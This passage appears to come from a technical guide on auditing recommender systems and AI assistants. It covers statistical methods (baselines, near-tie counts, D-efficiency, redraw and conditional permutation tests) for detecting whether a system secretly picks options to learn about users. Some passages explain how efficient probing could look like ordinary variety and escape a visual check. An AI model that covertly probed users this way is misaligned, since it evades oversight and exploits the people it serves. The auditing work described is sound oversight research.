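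Directed exploration of users' interests is in production too. *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that a short-video platform with billions of users already ran an upper-confidence-bound rule, among other models, to find each user's next interest. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method at Google, in which a language model reads a summary of what someone has watched, writes short descriptions of their interests, and adds new topics related to each one. The model's task is to propose novel, related topics, and nothing in the method estimates how much the viewer's response would reveal, although the resulting videos may look like attempts to test a guess about the viewer.

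Much of the exploration on these platforms is meant to learn about items. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) separates user exploration, which introduces people to new kinds of content, from item exploration, which gives new or obscure content a chance to find an audience. In its experiment on a short-video platform, reserving slots for new or obscure content more than doubled the number of videos that received over 100 positive interactions within a week. According to *PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), Pinterest explores new posts on the three surfaces that account for 92% of its impressions. It stops exploring a post once the post has enough engagement, or once even an optimistic estimate of its appeal is too low. Roblox's advertising system, built by Han and colleagues, makes one Thompson draw for each version of an ad, using estimates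 for an audience segment instead of for each user.

Item exploration is recognisable because it depends on how new an item is and how often anyone has seen it, but depends little on the system's uncertainty about the particular viewer. It also ends for all users at about the same time. If the baseline includes each item's age and number of past showings, many strange-looking menus become predictable.

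Diversity rules can also lead a system to vary its menus when it isn't probing users, since varied menus can win more acceptance than a list of close substitutes. LinkedIn's feed had rules against showing too many posts by the same people, or several posts in a row from outside a member's network. *From Features to Transformers* (2025) reports that daily active users fell by 0.18% when the company removed all its diversity rules in a test. *DEGR* (2026) reports that a new ranking system on the homepage of the Chinese retailer JD raised a measure of clicks by 1.22% with a constraint that favoured diversity and by 0.72% without it.

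Suppose the floor-plan assistant can show two plans at once, and the client judges each separately and accepts if either appeals. Two different standard plans succeed with probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. An open plan beside a closed one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91, whichever type the client is. An assistant choosing only for immediate acceptance should therefore show the mixed pair, even if it will never see the client again. The mixed pair is also more informative, because the client's pick usually reveals their type, so the assistant will look as if it chose the menu to sort clients.

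Users may also ask for variety. Bianchi (2025), in *Exploration on Demand*, tested a film recommender with a control that lets users fill part of the list from categories they rarely watch. The control made the lists more varied but less relevant. An auditor who didn't know that a user had turned it on couldn't explain the menus.

### Fitting a baseline and checking it

To build a baseline, the auditor first estimates how likely each user was to accept each candidate, using only the information the system had at the time. Menus the system picked at random are the best data for this, because they include options it would otherwise rarely show. The auditor then writes a selection rule that uses these estimates, along with any known filters, diversity rules and item exploration. The rule should have only a few adjustable numbers, such as the amount of noise and the weight on later rounds. The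 auditor chooses the values that make the menus in one part of the log most probable under the rule, then checks the rule's predictions on the rest.

Holding out whole clients is safer than splitting the log's rows at random. A client's second menu may depend on the answer to the first, so a random split would put related menus on both sides. The auditor should also hold out a later period, in case the system changed.

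Suppose the assistant could have shown any of the three plans to each of 1,000 new clients, and the log records 700 standard, 150 open and 150 closed. Epsilon-greedy with epsilon at 0.1 would have shown the standard plan about 933 times, which is far from the logged count. Raising epsilon to 0.45 fits all three counts exactly. Baselines are commonly scored by averaging −log₂ of the probability they gave to the plan that appeared, with lower scores being better. Raising epsilon improves the score from 1.54 bits to 1.18, and an auditor who stopped there would conclude that the assistant was only varying its choices at random.

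Held-out rounds with long-standing clients can show whether the assistant departs from the best-looking plan because of noise or because it is unsure of the client. A noisy rule should depart in about 300 of 1,000 rounds, however well the assistant knows the client. If the log shows only 30 departures, noise can't be the explanation, because the assistant departs mostly when it is unsure. Thompson sampling does too, so the next baseline to fit is one that maximizes acceptance over the long run. It becomes plausible that the assistant is seeking more information than acceptance requires only if reasonable long-run baselines also fail to explain informative menus.

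A baseline might predict 95% of menus well but fail on the few where a client's answer would have been most revealing, and an average score would hide this. The auditor should group the held-out menus by predicted probability and by information gain, and check in each group that menus with a predicted probability of 10% appear about 10% of the time. Where the baseline fails, it helps to know which stage of the system is responsible. Gudmundsson and colleagues measure what share of the posts entering each stage are new and how likely those new posts are to pass it. New posts disappeared at the ranking stage on one Pinterest surface and at the earlier retrieval stage in search. Measuring informative options in the same way would show whether they were already common among the candidates or whether the final ranking favoured them.

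A baseline can also be too flexible. If the auditor trains a flexible model to predict the system's menus from everything in the log, the model will learn any probing too, and that probing will then count as normal. The selection rule should contain only terms that make acceptance more likely, plus constraints that the company can document. The auditor can test the baseline by applying the same fitting procedure to a log known to contain surplus probing, such as one assembled from random rows with an invented rule. If the fitted baseline predicts those menus as well as ordinary ones, it is too flexible to use.

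## Near-tied pairs and systematic variation of attributes

A baseline predicts which menus an assistant would show if it were selecting only for acceptance. To look for departures from it, an auditor also needs to know what menus chosen for information look like, and market researchers have built such menus for decades. In *conjoint analysis*, a survey method, people compare hypothetical products that differ in several attributes, and the researcher uses their answers to estimate how much they value each attribute. In adaptive versions, each question depends on earlier answers. Sauré and Vielma write in *Ellipsoidal Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* that these methods are meant to minimise uncertainty about the respondent's preferences, as a probing assistant's menus would be.

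Survey designers pair products that the respondent will probably like about equally, and they vary the attributes so that they can separate each attribute's effect. They can also invent products, including ones nobody would want. An assistant has to choose from real candidates and usually needs the user to accept some of them, so any probing would probably be harder to see in its log than in a survey.

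### Near-ties in adaptive surveys

An assistant learns very little from a user's choice between two plans if the user is almost certain to prefer one of them. A *near-tie* is a pair of options that the assistant expects the user to like about equally. Survey researchers call the practice of seeking out such pairs *utility balance*.

Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, studied Adaptive Conjoint Analysis, a widely used commercial program. The program first asks respondents how important each feature is to them. It then shows two products at a time, and respondents rate how strongly they prefer one to the other. After each answer, the program updates its estimates of each feature's value. To choose the next pair, it starts from a set of pairs that vary the features evenly and applies utility balance, picking the pair whose two products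 are closest in estimated value.

Hauser and Toubia simulated this rule on products with ten yes-or-no features, all of them desirable. According to the paper's *Technical Appendix*, 1,000 simulated respondents each answered ten questions, with random errors. Each question presented a pair of products that differed in four features. For comparison, Hauser and Toubia also ran a version that picked pairs at random from the same set.

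| Which product has more of the four features | With utility balance | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Neither, they have two each | 69% | 37% |
| The expected favourite | 17% | 59% |
| The other one | 14% | 4% |

A product with three of the four features will usually beat a product with one, so the search for near-ties mostly selects pairs in which each product has two. When the products differed in three features, an even split was impossible, so the rule favoured pairs in which one valuable feature outweighed two lesser ones. The share of such pairs rose from 16% to 41%.

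An auditor could count features in this way without estimating any user's tastes, as long as users broadly agree on which features are desirable. If 37% of pairs were evenly divided on average, 14 or more out of 20 would be evenly divided by chance only about 3 times in 1,000. But the 37% comes from random picks in one simulated catalogue. An assistant that selects options users are likely to accept doesn't pick at random, so the auditor has to work out the comparison figure for each system.

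Near-ties are more useful when people choose than when they rate. A rating measures even a wide gap between two products. In Hauser and Toubia's simulations, utility balance made ratings 26.5% less efficient than a fixed questionnaire. In a real survey about laptop bags, respondents' errors were 16% larger with the program's questions than with fixed ones.

A choice shows only which product the respondent picked. If the respondent picks one product with probability *P*, what the researcher learns from the pair is proportional to *P*(1 − *P*), which is 0.25 for an even split and 0.09 for a 90–10 split. Huber and Zwerina (1996), in *The importance of utility balance in efficient choice designs*, found that balancing the options' utilities cut the number of respondents needed for a given accuracy by 10% to 50%. The gains were smaller but still substantial when the designers' initial estimates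 were badly wrong. Presentation logs mostly record choices, so these results apply to them better than the results about ratings do.

A near-tie is useful when the plans have real differences that roughly cancel out. Two identical plans tie exactly, but the client's choice between them is worthless as evidence.

### A bias in the estimates, and a dispute about it

Hauser and Toubia's main finding is that choosing near-ties one after another distorts the estimates. For example, a respondent values a bag's handle at 30 points and its pocket at 20. The program has them compare the two. The true difference is 10, but their answer is off by 20 in one direction or the other, so they report either 30 or −10. The program then has them compare the feature that now looks less valuable with nothing, because that seems to be the nearest tie. In this example, the second answer is accurate.

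| First answer | Second question measures | Handle estimate | Pocket estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | The pocket, at 20 | 20 + 30 = 50 | 20 |
| −10 | The handle, at 30 | 30 | 30 + 10 = 40 |
| Average | | 40 | 30 |

Both averages are 10 points too high, which is a third of the handle's true value and half of the pocket's. Hauser and Toubia compare this to the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the winning bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the prize. The program picks the pair with the smallest estimated difference, and that estimate is often small partly because of an error, so the true difference tends to be larger than the estimate.

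In one simulation with identical respondents, a feature worth 10 was estimated at 11.8 and a feature worth 100 at 111.6. The bias disappeared when the researchers kept the program's questions but replaced the errors in the answers with fresh ones, which confirms that the bias comes from choosing questions in response to earlier errors. In the laptop-bag survey, estimates from the 80 people who got the program's questions were also larger, on average by 42%, than estimates from the 88 people who got fixed ones. The estimated amount people would pay for a handle was $27.91 in the first group and $15.54 in the second. The two groups were different people, though, and Hauser and Toubia treat the comparison as only suggestive.

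An auditor who identifies near-ties from the system's own predictions will find too many, because some pairs that the system rated as equal will not have been close for the user. Estimates based on randomly chosen menus avoid this problem.

Liu, Otter and Allenby (2007), in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing*, replied that once the data are collected, an analyst can ignore how the program chose its questions. They appeal to the *likelihood principle*, which holds that everything the data reveal about someone's preferences is contained in the likelihood function, which gives the probability of those data under each possible set of preferences. The program's choice of question depended only on earlier answers, which the analyst also has, so it adds nothing to that function. An analyst who receives the answers 30 and 20 about the bag should draw the same conclusion whether the program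 adapted its questions or a researcher fixed them in advance.

Hauser and Toubia ask how far off the estimates would be on average if the survey were run many times, while Liu and colleagues ask what to conclude from one set of answers. Both can be right, but Liu and colleagues' reply depends on the analyst having all the answers that influenced the questions.

Danaf, Guevara and colleagues (2020), in *Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts*, extended the argument to recommender systems and tested the effect of leaving out some answers. They simulated 10,000 people choosing among monthly transport plans over 16 menus. The first two menus were random. Each later menu contained the three of ten candidate plans that the system estimated the person would value most. Estimates that used every menu had no significant bias. The third menu alone gave an average value of $191 a month for access to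 public transport, when the true value was $100. Menus three to sixteen together gave the correct $100, but the estimate of how much people liked subscribing at all was still inaccurate.

A log that starts partway through a client's history can therefore mislead an auditor about the client's tastes, especially if the log is short. Since the baseline and the information gain both depend on those tastes, the auditor should ask for each client's log from the first menu.

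Danaf and colleagues also point out that a recommender usually shows people what they are likely to choose, while an adaptive survey often makes the option someone has just chosen worse, to see whether they will switch. A floor-plan assistant that kept raising the price of whatever its client had just accepted would be acting like a survey.

### Why an even split is not enough

Clients may split evenly between two options because different types of client want different things, or because nobody has a strong preference. Suppose the assistant shows a new client an open plan beside a closed one, and clients pick their preferred layout nine times in ten. The assistant expects a 50–50 split, and the client's choice provides 0.53 bits about their type. If it shows a standard plan beside its mirror image instead, it also expects a 50–50 split, but the choice provides no information about the client's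 type because both types are equally likely to pick either plan.

A question with less evenly split answers can yield more information. In a Twenty Questions example from Choudhury and colleagues, the answer to whether the person is an artist is easier to guess than the answer about thrash and death metal (an entropy of 0.56 bits against 0.89), yet the artist question gains 0.15 bits and the metal question gains almost nothing.

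Choudhury and colleagues also tested how much the distinction matters in play. They compared several ways of choosing questions, each with 100 target celebrities. Two of the models gave these success rates:

| How the next question was chosen | GPT-4o | Mistral-Large |
|---|---|---|
| The model simply asks a question | 45% | 19% |
| The model picks the candidate question it judges most informative | 50% | 36% |
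| Most even split of the possible answers | 63% | 63% |
| Highest entropy of the predicted reply | 64% | 68% |
| Highest information gain | 86% | 91% |

Looking for an even split helped a good deal with questions about celebrities, since most have definite answers, but it helped less with matters of taste. In a second test, a model asked five multiple-choice questions to learn a user's taste in films and then recommended ten films. Choosing questions by entropy was no better than simply prompting the model, while choosing them by information gain led to higher-rated recommendations.

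These results show that developers can make a language model choose questions for the information the answers will provide. They are weaker evidence about what an assistant does unprompted. The models tested are now old, and although they performed poorly with simple prompting, a current model might ask informative questions without being told to. A second language model also played the user throughout, and real people may answer less consistently.

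An even split is enough when answers are free of noise. *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (Chen, Liu and Xu, 2026) describes such a method for robo-advisors, programs that give investment advice. The client chooses between a sure amount and a gamble. The program finds the amount whose value to the client is most uncertain and sets the odds of the gamble so that either answer halves the range of possible values. For example, on a scale where £1,000 is worth 1 and nothing is worth 0, £400 might be worth anything from 0.4 to 0.8 to a client. The program would offer £400 or a 60% chance of £1,000. If the client takes the £400, it is worth at least 0.6 to them, and if they take the gamble, the £400 is worth at most 0.6. In the paper's numerical tests, this method narrowed down the client's preferences much faster than the existing methods did.

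An auditor who knew the possible ranges could recognise this method in a log, because every offer would fall where the uncertainty was greatest. Counting even splits would be a cruder check, because it would flag the robo-advisor but also every pair of options between which clients have no preference.

### Varying several attributes at once

A system can also learn from the way attributes vary across a series of menus, even if no single menu looks unusual. Suppose every open plan an assistant shows has a flat roof and every closed plan has a pitched one. A client who keeps choosing the open plans may like the layout or the roof, and nobody can tell which from the log. Kuhfeld (1997), in *Efficient Experimental Designs Using Computerized Searches*, calls two effects *confounded* if a researcher can't distinguish them. A design is *balanced* if every level of an attribute, such as flat and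 pitched, appears equally often. It is *orthogonal* if the researcher can estimate the effect of each attribute independently of the others.

*D-efficiency* combines these properties in one score. It measures how precisely one could estimate all the effects together from a set of questions. *From Prompts to Preferences* (Brauner, 2026) describes a recent survey platform that generates its questionnaires by maximising D-efficiency.

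To calculate D-efficiency for pairs of floor plans, code each attribute by the difference between the left plan and the right one. For layout, the code is +1 if only the left plan is open, −1 if only the right plan is open, and 0 if the layouts are the same. Code the roof in the same way, with +1 if only the left plan has a flat roof. The codes form a table *X* with one row per pair and one column per attribute. For *N* pairs and *p* attributes,

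D-efficiency = det(*X*ᵀ*X*)^(1/*p*) ÷ *N*

With two attributes this reduces to √(*ab* − *c*²) ÷ *N*, where *a* is the number of pairs that differ in layout and *b* is the number that differ in roof. The term *c* is the product of the two codes in each pair, summed over all pairs. It is zero when the attributes vary independently and grows as they vary together.

| Four pairs | Codes (layout, roof) | *a*, *b*, *c* | D-efficiency |
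|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | (+1, +1) twice, (+1, −1) twice | 4, 4, 0 | 1 |
| Three of one pattern, one of the other | (+1, +1) three times, (+1, −1) once | 4, 4, 2 | 0.87 |
| One attribute at a time | (+1, 0) twice, (0, +1) twice | 2, 2, 0 | 0.5 |
| Fully confounded | (+1, +1) four times | 4, 4, 4 | 0 |

An assistant that changes one attribute at a time would be the easiest to notice in a log. The client sees the same plan with two different roofs, then the same plan with two different layouts, which looks like an experiment. But this pattern scores only 0.5 and needs eight pairs to match the precision of four orthogonal ones. In the orthogonal set, both attributes change in every pair, which looks like ordinary variety, so an auditor searching by eye would probably miss the more efficient system.

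Efficient designs also favour extremes. Kuhfeld gives an example with two numerical attributes at three levels each, giving nine possible products. Nine different sets of four products are orthogonal, but the most efficient set uses only the four corners, where each attribute is at its highest or lowest level. If an assistant can draw plans of 80, 100 or 120 square metres, it will learn most about a client's taste for space from the smallest and the largest. A client who is happy with 100 square metres might then hardly ever see a plan of that size, whereas an assistant aiming only to get plans accepted would have little reason to avoid it.

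These scores treat every answer as equally informative, which is reasonable for ratings. For choices, the auditor has to multiply each pair's contribution by *P*(1 − *P*), which gives near-ties the most weight. For example, if an open layout triples the odds that a client chooses a plan, and a flat roof triples them again, the client will choose an open plan with a flat roof over a closed plan with a pitched roof 90% of the time. If the flat roof is on the closed plan instead, the two preferences cancel out and the pair is a tie.

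Each tie has a weight of 0.25, compared with 0.09 for an easy pair. But four such ties only compare the client's taste in layouts with their taste in roofs, so they can't show how strong either taste is, and the weighted score is 0. Three ties and one easy pair score 0.13, and two of each score 0.15, the highest possible score for four pairs of these kinds. Hauser and Toubia found the same problem with ratings, where perfect utility balance makes the determinant zero. A competent probing system would therefore mix near-ties with easier pairs, and an auditor who looked only for near-ties could underestimate such a system.

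### Comparing the log with redrawn menus

No D-efficiency score is suspicious in itself. Kuhfeld warns that the ideal design may be impossible in practice, and advises using the score only to compare designs for the same situation. Information gain and the share of near-ties also need a comparison. For all three measures, the natural comparison is with the menus that the baseline would have drawn from the same candidates.

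1. Before looking at the results, choose the scores and the part of the log to test.
2. Score each logged menu, using only what the system knew about the user at the time. For D-efficiency, score how much the new pair adds to the determinant, given the pairs that the user has already seen.
3. For every logged menu, draw a replacement from its own candidate set, with the baseline's probabilities, and score it in the same way.
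4. Repeat the redraw many times, and count how many of the redrawn logs score at least as high as the real one.

The *p*-value, which is roughly the probability of a score this high if the baseline were right, is

*p* = (1 + number of redrawn logs scoring at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of redraws).

When redrawing a menu, the auditor keeps the user's earlier history as logged, because a different early menu might have changed the user's answer and everything that followed, and nobody knows what the user would have chosen. Danaf and colleagues describe a menu rule in the form this test needs: it gives the probability of each menu given the candidates and the user's history. The rule must be partly random. If the baseline always picked the same menu, every redraw would produce the same log, and a single departure from it, for any reason, would look conclusive.

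Suppose 200 new clients could each have seen a standard, open or closed plan. The fitted baseline assigns probability 0.7 to the standard plan and 0.15 to each of the others. The redrawn logs would contain about 60 open or closed plans on average, or 0.16 bits per menu, and about 95% of the logs would average between 0.13 and 0.19 bits. If the real log contains 90 such plans, its average is 0.24 bits. Probably none of 999 redrawn logs would score that high, which would give a *p*-value of 0.001.

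The auditor should repeat the test using the entropy of the predicted response instead of information gain. In this example, the entropy is about 0.98 bits per menu in both the real log and the redrawn ones, because the answer to the standard plan is nearly as unpredictable as the answer to the others. The real log therefore has an excess only of menus that reveal the client's type. If it also had too many options that clients were merely undecided about, such as mirror-image plans, the more likely explanation would be that the system was bad at predicting what people want.

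An auditor who tries many scores and reports only the one that stands out is more likely to report a false alarm. With ten independent scores and a 5% false-alarm rate on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. The auditor can instead explore scores on half of the users and test the most promising one on the other half.

A low *p*-value counts only against the baseline that produced the redraws, so the auditor needs to redraw under a long-run baseline as well.

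### Innocent reasons for informative menus

Ordinary ranking creates near-ties. If ten candidates have predicted acceptance rates drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, two picked at random differ by 0.33 on average, but the top two differ by only 0.09. With 100 candidates, the top two differ by about 0.01. An assistant that always shows its two best options will therefore show closer pairs than a random rule would, even if it isn't probing the user. Comparing its pairs with random ones, as in Hauser and Toubia's simulations, would flag this assistant, but comparing them with pairs redrawn under a baseline that ranks by predicted acceptance would not.

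Near-ties can also help the user. Someone choosing a house may want to see a small plan with a large garden beside a large plan with a small one, because the comparison makes them consider whether they care more about indoor space or the garden. If one plan is better in every respect, the comparison does little to help them decide. The auditor can use randomly chosen menus to check whether clients accept more often when they see a trade-off. If they do, the baseline should include trade-offs.

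Near ties and systematic variation can both come from the catalogue. Better products usually cost more, so quality and price tend to offset each other and leave options nearly tied. If a car maker sells every engine with every trim, its catalogue is orthogonal, and even random menus from it will have a high D-efficiency. If every flat-roofed house plan is also open-plan, the assistant can't separate the two attributes. Redrawing menus from the logged candidate set accounts for these effects, provided the system didn't shape the candidate set itself. In one version of Choudhury and colleagues' procedure, the language model is told to propose questions that divide the remaining possibilities about evenly, and the program scores them afterwards. Most of those candidates would be informative, so redrawn menus would be informative too, and the test would miss much of the probing. For systems that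 draft their own options, the auditor should also compare the drafts with those the same model produces when told only to please the user.

Poor prediction can make almost any pair look like a near-tie. An assistant that has no data on a new client may give every plan a predicted acceptance of about 0.5, so any two plans it shows will appear evenly matched. This is another reason to score the menus with the auditor's own estimates. If most of the near-ties disappear under those estimates, they came from the system's poor predictions and are not evidence that it was selecting for close comparisons.

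Developers may also be collecting training data. Many companies train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, and *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that many such comparisons are uninformative. Its algorithm gathers a batch of pairs and uses D-efficiency to decide which to show people. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports that this approach has become particularly popular. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) selects the pairs before collecting any feedback, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) discusses choosing the people as well as the pairs.

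A chatbot that sometimes shows two answers and asks which is better may be running a programme of this kind. Its menus would rightly fail the redraw test, because somebody chose them for the information they would yield. But the main purpose is usually to train a model for everyone, and pairs selected before any feedback can't target what one user has already revealed. The auditor should ask the developer which menus belonged to such a programme and test the rest separately.

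## Whether the next options depend on earlier answers

The redraw test compares each menu with others the assistant could have shown at that moment. Probing can also show up in the order of the menus, because the most informative question changes with every answer.

*Adaptivity* means that later menus depend on a user's earlier responses. Every personalised system has it. A film service that shows more westerns to someone who watches westerns is using that person's responses, but its purpose may only be to recommend films they will like.

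Adaptivity alone does not show that a system is probing. The auditor also has to show that the menus target the system's remaining uncertainty about the user. It still makes sense to test for adaptivity first, because a system that ignores earlier answers can't follow up on them and could at most work through a fixed questionnaire.

### Predicting the next menu with and without the answers

To test whether menus depend on the user's earlier responses, the auditor predicts each menu with two models. One gets the candidate set and whatever the system knew about the user before the first menu, such as a sign-up form. The other also gets the earlier responses. If the responses don't affect the menus, the second model should predict them no better than the first.

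Suppose the assistant first shows 400 new clients an open plan, and half of them accept it. It then shows an open plan to 160 of the 200 who accepted and a closed plan to 160 of the 200 who refused. The remaining 40 in each group see the other type of plan. Without the clients' answers, the best prediction of which plan comes next is 50–50, which scores 1 bit per menu. With the answers, the score falls to h(0.8), or about 0.72 bits, a reduction of 0.28 bits per menu.

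A model with more information nearly always fits a little better, even when the extra information is useless. To measure how much improvement useless information would produce, the auditor swaps response histories between comparable users and refits the second model. *Analysis of Conditional Randomisation and Permutation schemes* (2022) describes the procedure, which sorts the rows into groups that share the same background, shuffles one variable within each group, recomputes the score and repeats. The *p*-value is calculated as in the redraw test. In the example, about 95% of the shuffled logs would show a gain below 0.007 bits, so a gain of 0.28 bits is far too large to be chance.

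The users who exchange histories have to be comparable. Suppose half of the 400 clients have children, which the assistant knows from the sign-up form. It shows closed plans to 80% of the families and open plans to 80% of everyone else, whatever they said about the first plan. Families refuse the first open plan 80% of the time, while the others accept it 80% of the time. Of the clients who accepted, 68% then see another open plan, compared with 32% of those who refused. An auditor who overlooked the sign-up form and shuffled answers across all 400 clients would find a gain of about 0.10 bits and wrongly conclude that the assistant was reacting to their answers. Shuffling separately among families and among the others removes this effect.

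*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) warns of the same confusion in audits of live platforms. It models a feed as a response to the signals attached to an account (such as a declared age) and the account's history. Comparing accounts that differ in both mixes up the two effects. The paper varies the signals and holds behaviour fixed. To test whether later options depend on earlier answers, an auditor needs to compare accounts with the same signals but different answers.

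Grouping works when users' backgrounds take only a few values. Berrett, Wang and colleagues (2018) point out in *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* that with a rich background nearly every row is unique, which leaves almost no matching users to exchange. This happens quickly in a presentation log. With three plans and two possible answers, each round can go six ways, so there are 1,296 possible histories after four rounds. The usual remedy is to group users with roughly similar histories, but the false-alarm rate is then no longer guaranteed. Berrett and colleagues also cite a proof by Shah and Peters that, for continuous data, no test can control its false-alarm rate in every case and still detect any kind of dependence better than guessing, so the auditor has to make some assumption.

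Berrett and colleagues' own method requires a good estimate of how the shuffled variable depends on the background. In an audit, this is an estimate of how likely each user was to accept, which the auditor needs for the baseline anyway. The method uses these estimates to make the more probable exchanges more often. Suppose one client had a 0.9 chance of accepting and did accept, while another had a 0.2 chance and refused. The logged answers have probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the exchanged ones 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the two clients trade answers in about 3% of the shuffles. Two clients who each had a 0.5 chance trade half the time. The test is exact if the estimates are right, and Berrett and colleagues prove that small errors in them raise the false-alarm rate only slightly.

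### Copied accounts on TikTok

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, created comparable users instead of searching for them. They recorded the data TikTok's app sent to its servers from one account, then replayed it from new accounts, so that TikTok registered the same viewing history for each. To test the method, they copied an account that had watched cooking videos and skipped the rest. The four copies received about as much cooking content as the original, and considerably more than three accounts with no history.

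The researchers then made six copies of an account with an established interest in cooking and had them behave differently over the next 200 videos. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for copies that kept watching it, 16% for copies that skipped it, and 4.75% for copies that marked it "Not Interested". All six had started with the same history, so their later responses caused the differences.

This is strong evidence that the system adapts, but a recommender optimized only for acceptance would behave in much the same way. The cooking videos that still reached the skipping accounts might have been checks on whether the interest had really gone, or they might equally have come from an estimate that was slow to update.

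### Why plain shuffling fails on an adaptive log

Shuffling answers tests the hypothesis that menus don't depend on them. That hypothesis is false for every personalised system, so the test is of little further use once the auditor knows that a system adapts. The useful comparison is with a system that adapts in the ordinary way, by showing people more of what they accept. A plain shuffle can't provide this comparison because it destroys that pattern too.

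Suppose an assistant first shows an open or a closed plan with equal probability. After an acceptance, it shows the same kind of plan again 90% of the time, and after a refusal, it switches to the other kind 90% of the time. One client accepts an open plan, refuses a second open plan, and accepts a closed one. These three rounds could have come in six orders, but some are far more likely than others under this rule.

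| Order of the three rounds | Probability of the menus under the rule | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Open accepted, open refused, closed accepted (as logged) | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405 | 79% |
| Open refused, closed accepted, open accepted | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.045 | 9% |
| Closed accepted, open accepted, open refused | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.045 | 9% |
| Each of the other three orders | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005 | 1% |

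The logged order is the only one in which every new menu follows from the previous answer. A plain shuffle gives all six orders equal weight, so the probability of this order is one in six. With three such clients, the *p*-value would be 1 in 216, and the auditor would report a striking pattern. Under the assistant's actual rule, the same result occurs half the time.

*Randomization Tests for Adaptively Collected Data* (Nair and Janson, 2023) corrects the shuffle with weights like those in the table. The probability of a whole log is the product of two parts, one from the selection rule and one from the users' responses. If users' tastes don't change and every round offers the same candidates, the second part is the same for every order and cancels out, leaving the product of the selection probabilities. The *p*-value is the total weight of the orders that score at least as high as the real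 one.

This requires more information than a log usually holds. A logged selection probability applies only to the menu that appeared, given the history that occurred. To weight a different order, the auditor has to know what the rule would have done after a history that didn't occur, so the auditor needs the rule itself or a fitted baseline in its place. Nair and Janson take the rule as known and use the test to learn about the responses, such as whether they change over time. An auditor is instead trying to learn about the rule, so a low *p*-value from a test based on the acceptance baseline means either that the baseline is wrong or that the clients' tastes have shifted.

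Ham and Qiu (2022), in *Hypothesis Testing in Adaptively Sampled Data*, test whether an attribute, such as a political candidate's gender, affects people's answers in an adaptive survey. They note that independence between the attribute and the answers is "trivially false" over the whole log, because the selection rule used earlier answers to choose later attributes. Their test keeps every answer fixed and reruns the selection rule to redraw the attribute round by round, feeding each redrawn value into the next draw. Keeping the answers fixed is valid because people would have given the same answers if the attribute had no effect. The test also requires that the other attributes did not depend on earlier values of the one being tested.

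An auditor could use this test to find out whether clients care about roofs. If they don't, their answers to different roofs reveal nothing about them, and an assistant that keeps varying the roof learns little from it. The same method can't redraw layouts, since a client who accepted an open plan might well have refused a closed one. Like the redraw test, it needs a rule with some randomness, although Nair and Janson's weighted test can still detect effects in some cases without randomness.

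### Running the whole system again with simulated users

Where menus do affect answers, the auditor can simulate the answers as well. Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023) did this in *Did we personalize?* for HeartSteps, a trial of a phone app for people with high blood pressure. Five times a day, the app used a variant of Thompson sampling to choose whether to send each of 91 users a suggestion to be active. It learned about each user separately. For some users, the app's forecasts settled into a steady pattern, which could suggest that it had learned what suited them. The researchers used simulation to check whether chance could produce such patterns.

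The researchers scored each user by how often the app predicted that sending a suggestion would be better than not sending one. Of the 63 users with enough reliable data, 18 had scores of at least 90% or at most 10%, which looked like personalisation. The researchers then reran the app's algorithm on simulated versions of the same users, for whom the suggestions had no effect. About 20% of the 500 simulated trials produced more than 18 extreme scores. An algorithm that chooses partly at random can therefore appear to have learned a lot about its users even when its suggestions have no effect on them.

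The results were more favourable to the app when high and low scores were counted separately. Seventeen of the 18 users had scores of at least 90%, more than in any simulated trial, and only one had a score of 10% or less, fewer than in any simulated trial. Thirteen of the 18 had scores that their own simulations rarely matched. The choice of score also mattered when the researchers tested which facts about users the app had responded to. They found good evidence that it responded to how variable someone's recent step counts were and to whether the person was at home or work, but none that it responded to how much the person used the app.

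Ghosh and colleagues define personalisation as learning which action brings more reward and then choosing it more often, so they test for the pursuit of acceptance. To look for probing, an auditor would fill the simulation with clients who have realistic tastes and run the acceptance baseline on them. The auditor would then measure how often the baseline's menus follow up uncertain points as much as the menus in the real log do. The result depends on how closely the simulated clients match real ones. If real clients change their minds more than simulated ones do, an ordinary recommender will seem oddly persistent in following up uncertain points.

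### Whether the next menu goes where uncertainty remains

In the floor-plan example, a client who has accepted one open plan will accept a second with probability 0.82 and a closed plan with probability 0.18. Showing either plan would yield 0.21 bits of information, because accepting one reveals as much as refusing the other. An assistant seeking acceptance should show another open plan, while one seeking only information should have no preference.

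Suppose the acceptance-seeking assistant shows a closed plan by mistake 5% of the time, and the information-seeking assistant picks each layout with probability 0.5. A closed plan is then 0.5 ÷ 0.05 = 10 times as probable under information seeking as under acceptance seeking, and an open plan is 0.5 ÷ 0.95 = 0.53 times as probable. If five clients each accepted an open plan, and the assistant then showed closed plans to two and open plans to three, the combined ratio is 10² × 0.53³, or about 15 to 1 in favour of information seeking.

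That ratio depends heavily on the assumed error rate.

| How often the acceptance seeker shows a closed plan | Ratio for each closed plan | Ratio for each open plan | Two closed, three open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 0.51 | 322 |
| 5% | 10 | 0.53 | 15 |
| 10% | 5 | 0.56 | 4.3 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 0.63 | 1.5 |

The 10% row describes Thompson sampling, which would draw the closed type one time in ten at this point. The five menus are weak evidence against that rule. An auditor who picked the error rate after seeing the menus could get almost any answer, so the rate has to come from other data, such as the fitted baseline.

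The comparison also cannot detect an assistant that wants both acceptance and information. Such an assistant would show another open plan, since a closed one yields no more information and is much less likely to succeed. These five menus can therefore reveal only an assistant that puts almost no weight on acceptance. To detect one with both motives, the auditor needs cases where the plan most likely to be accepted is not the most informative one.

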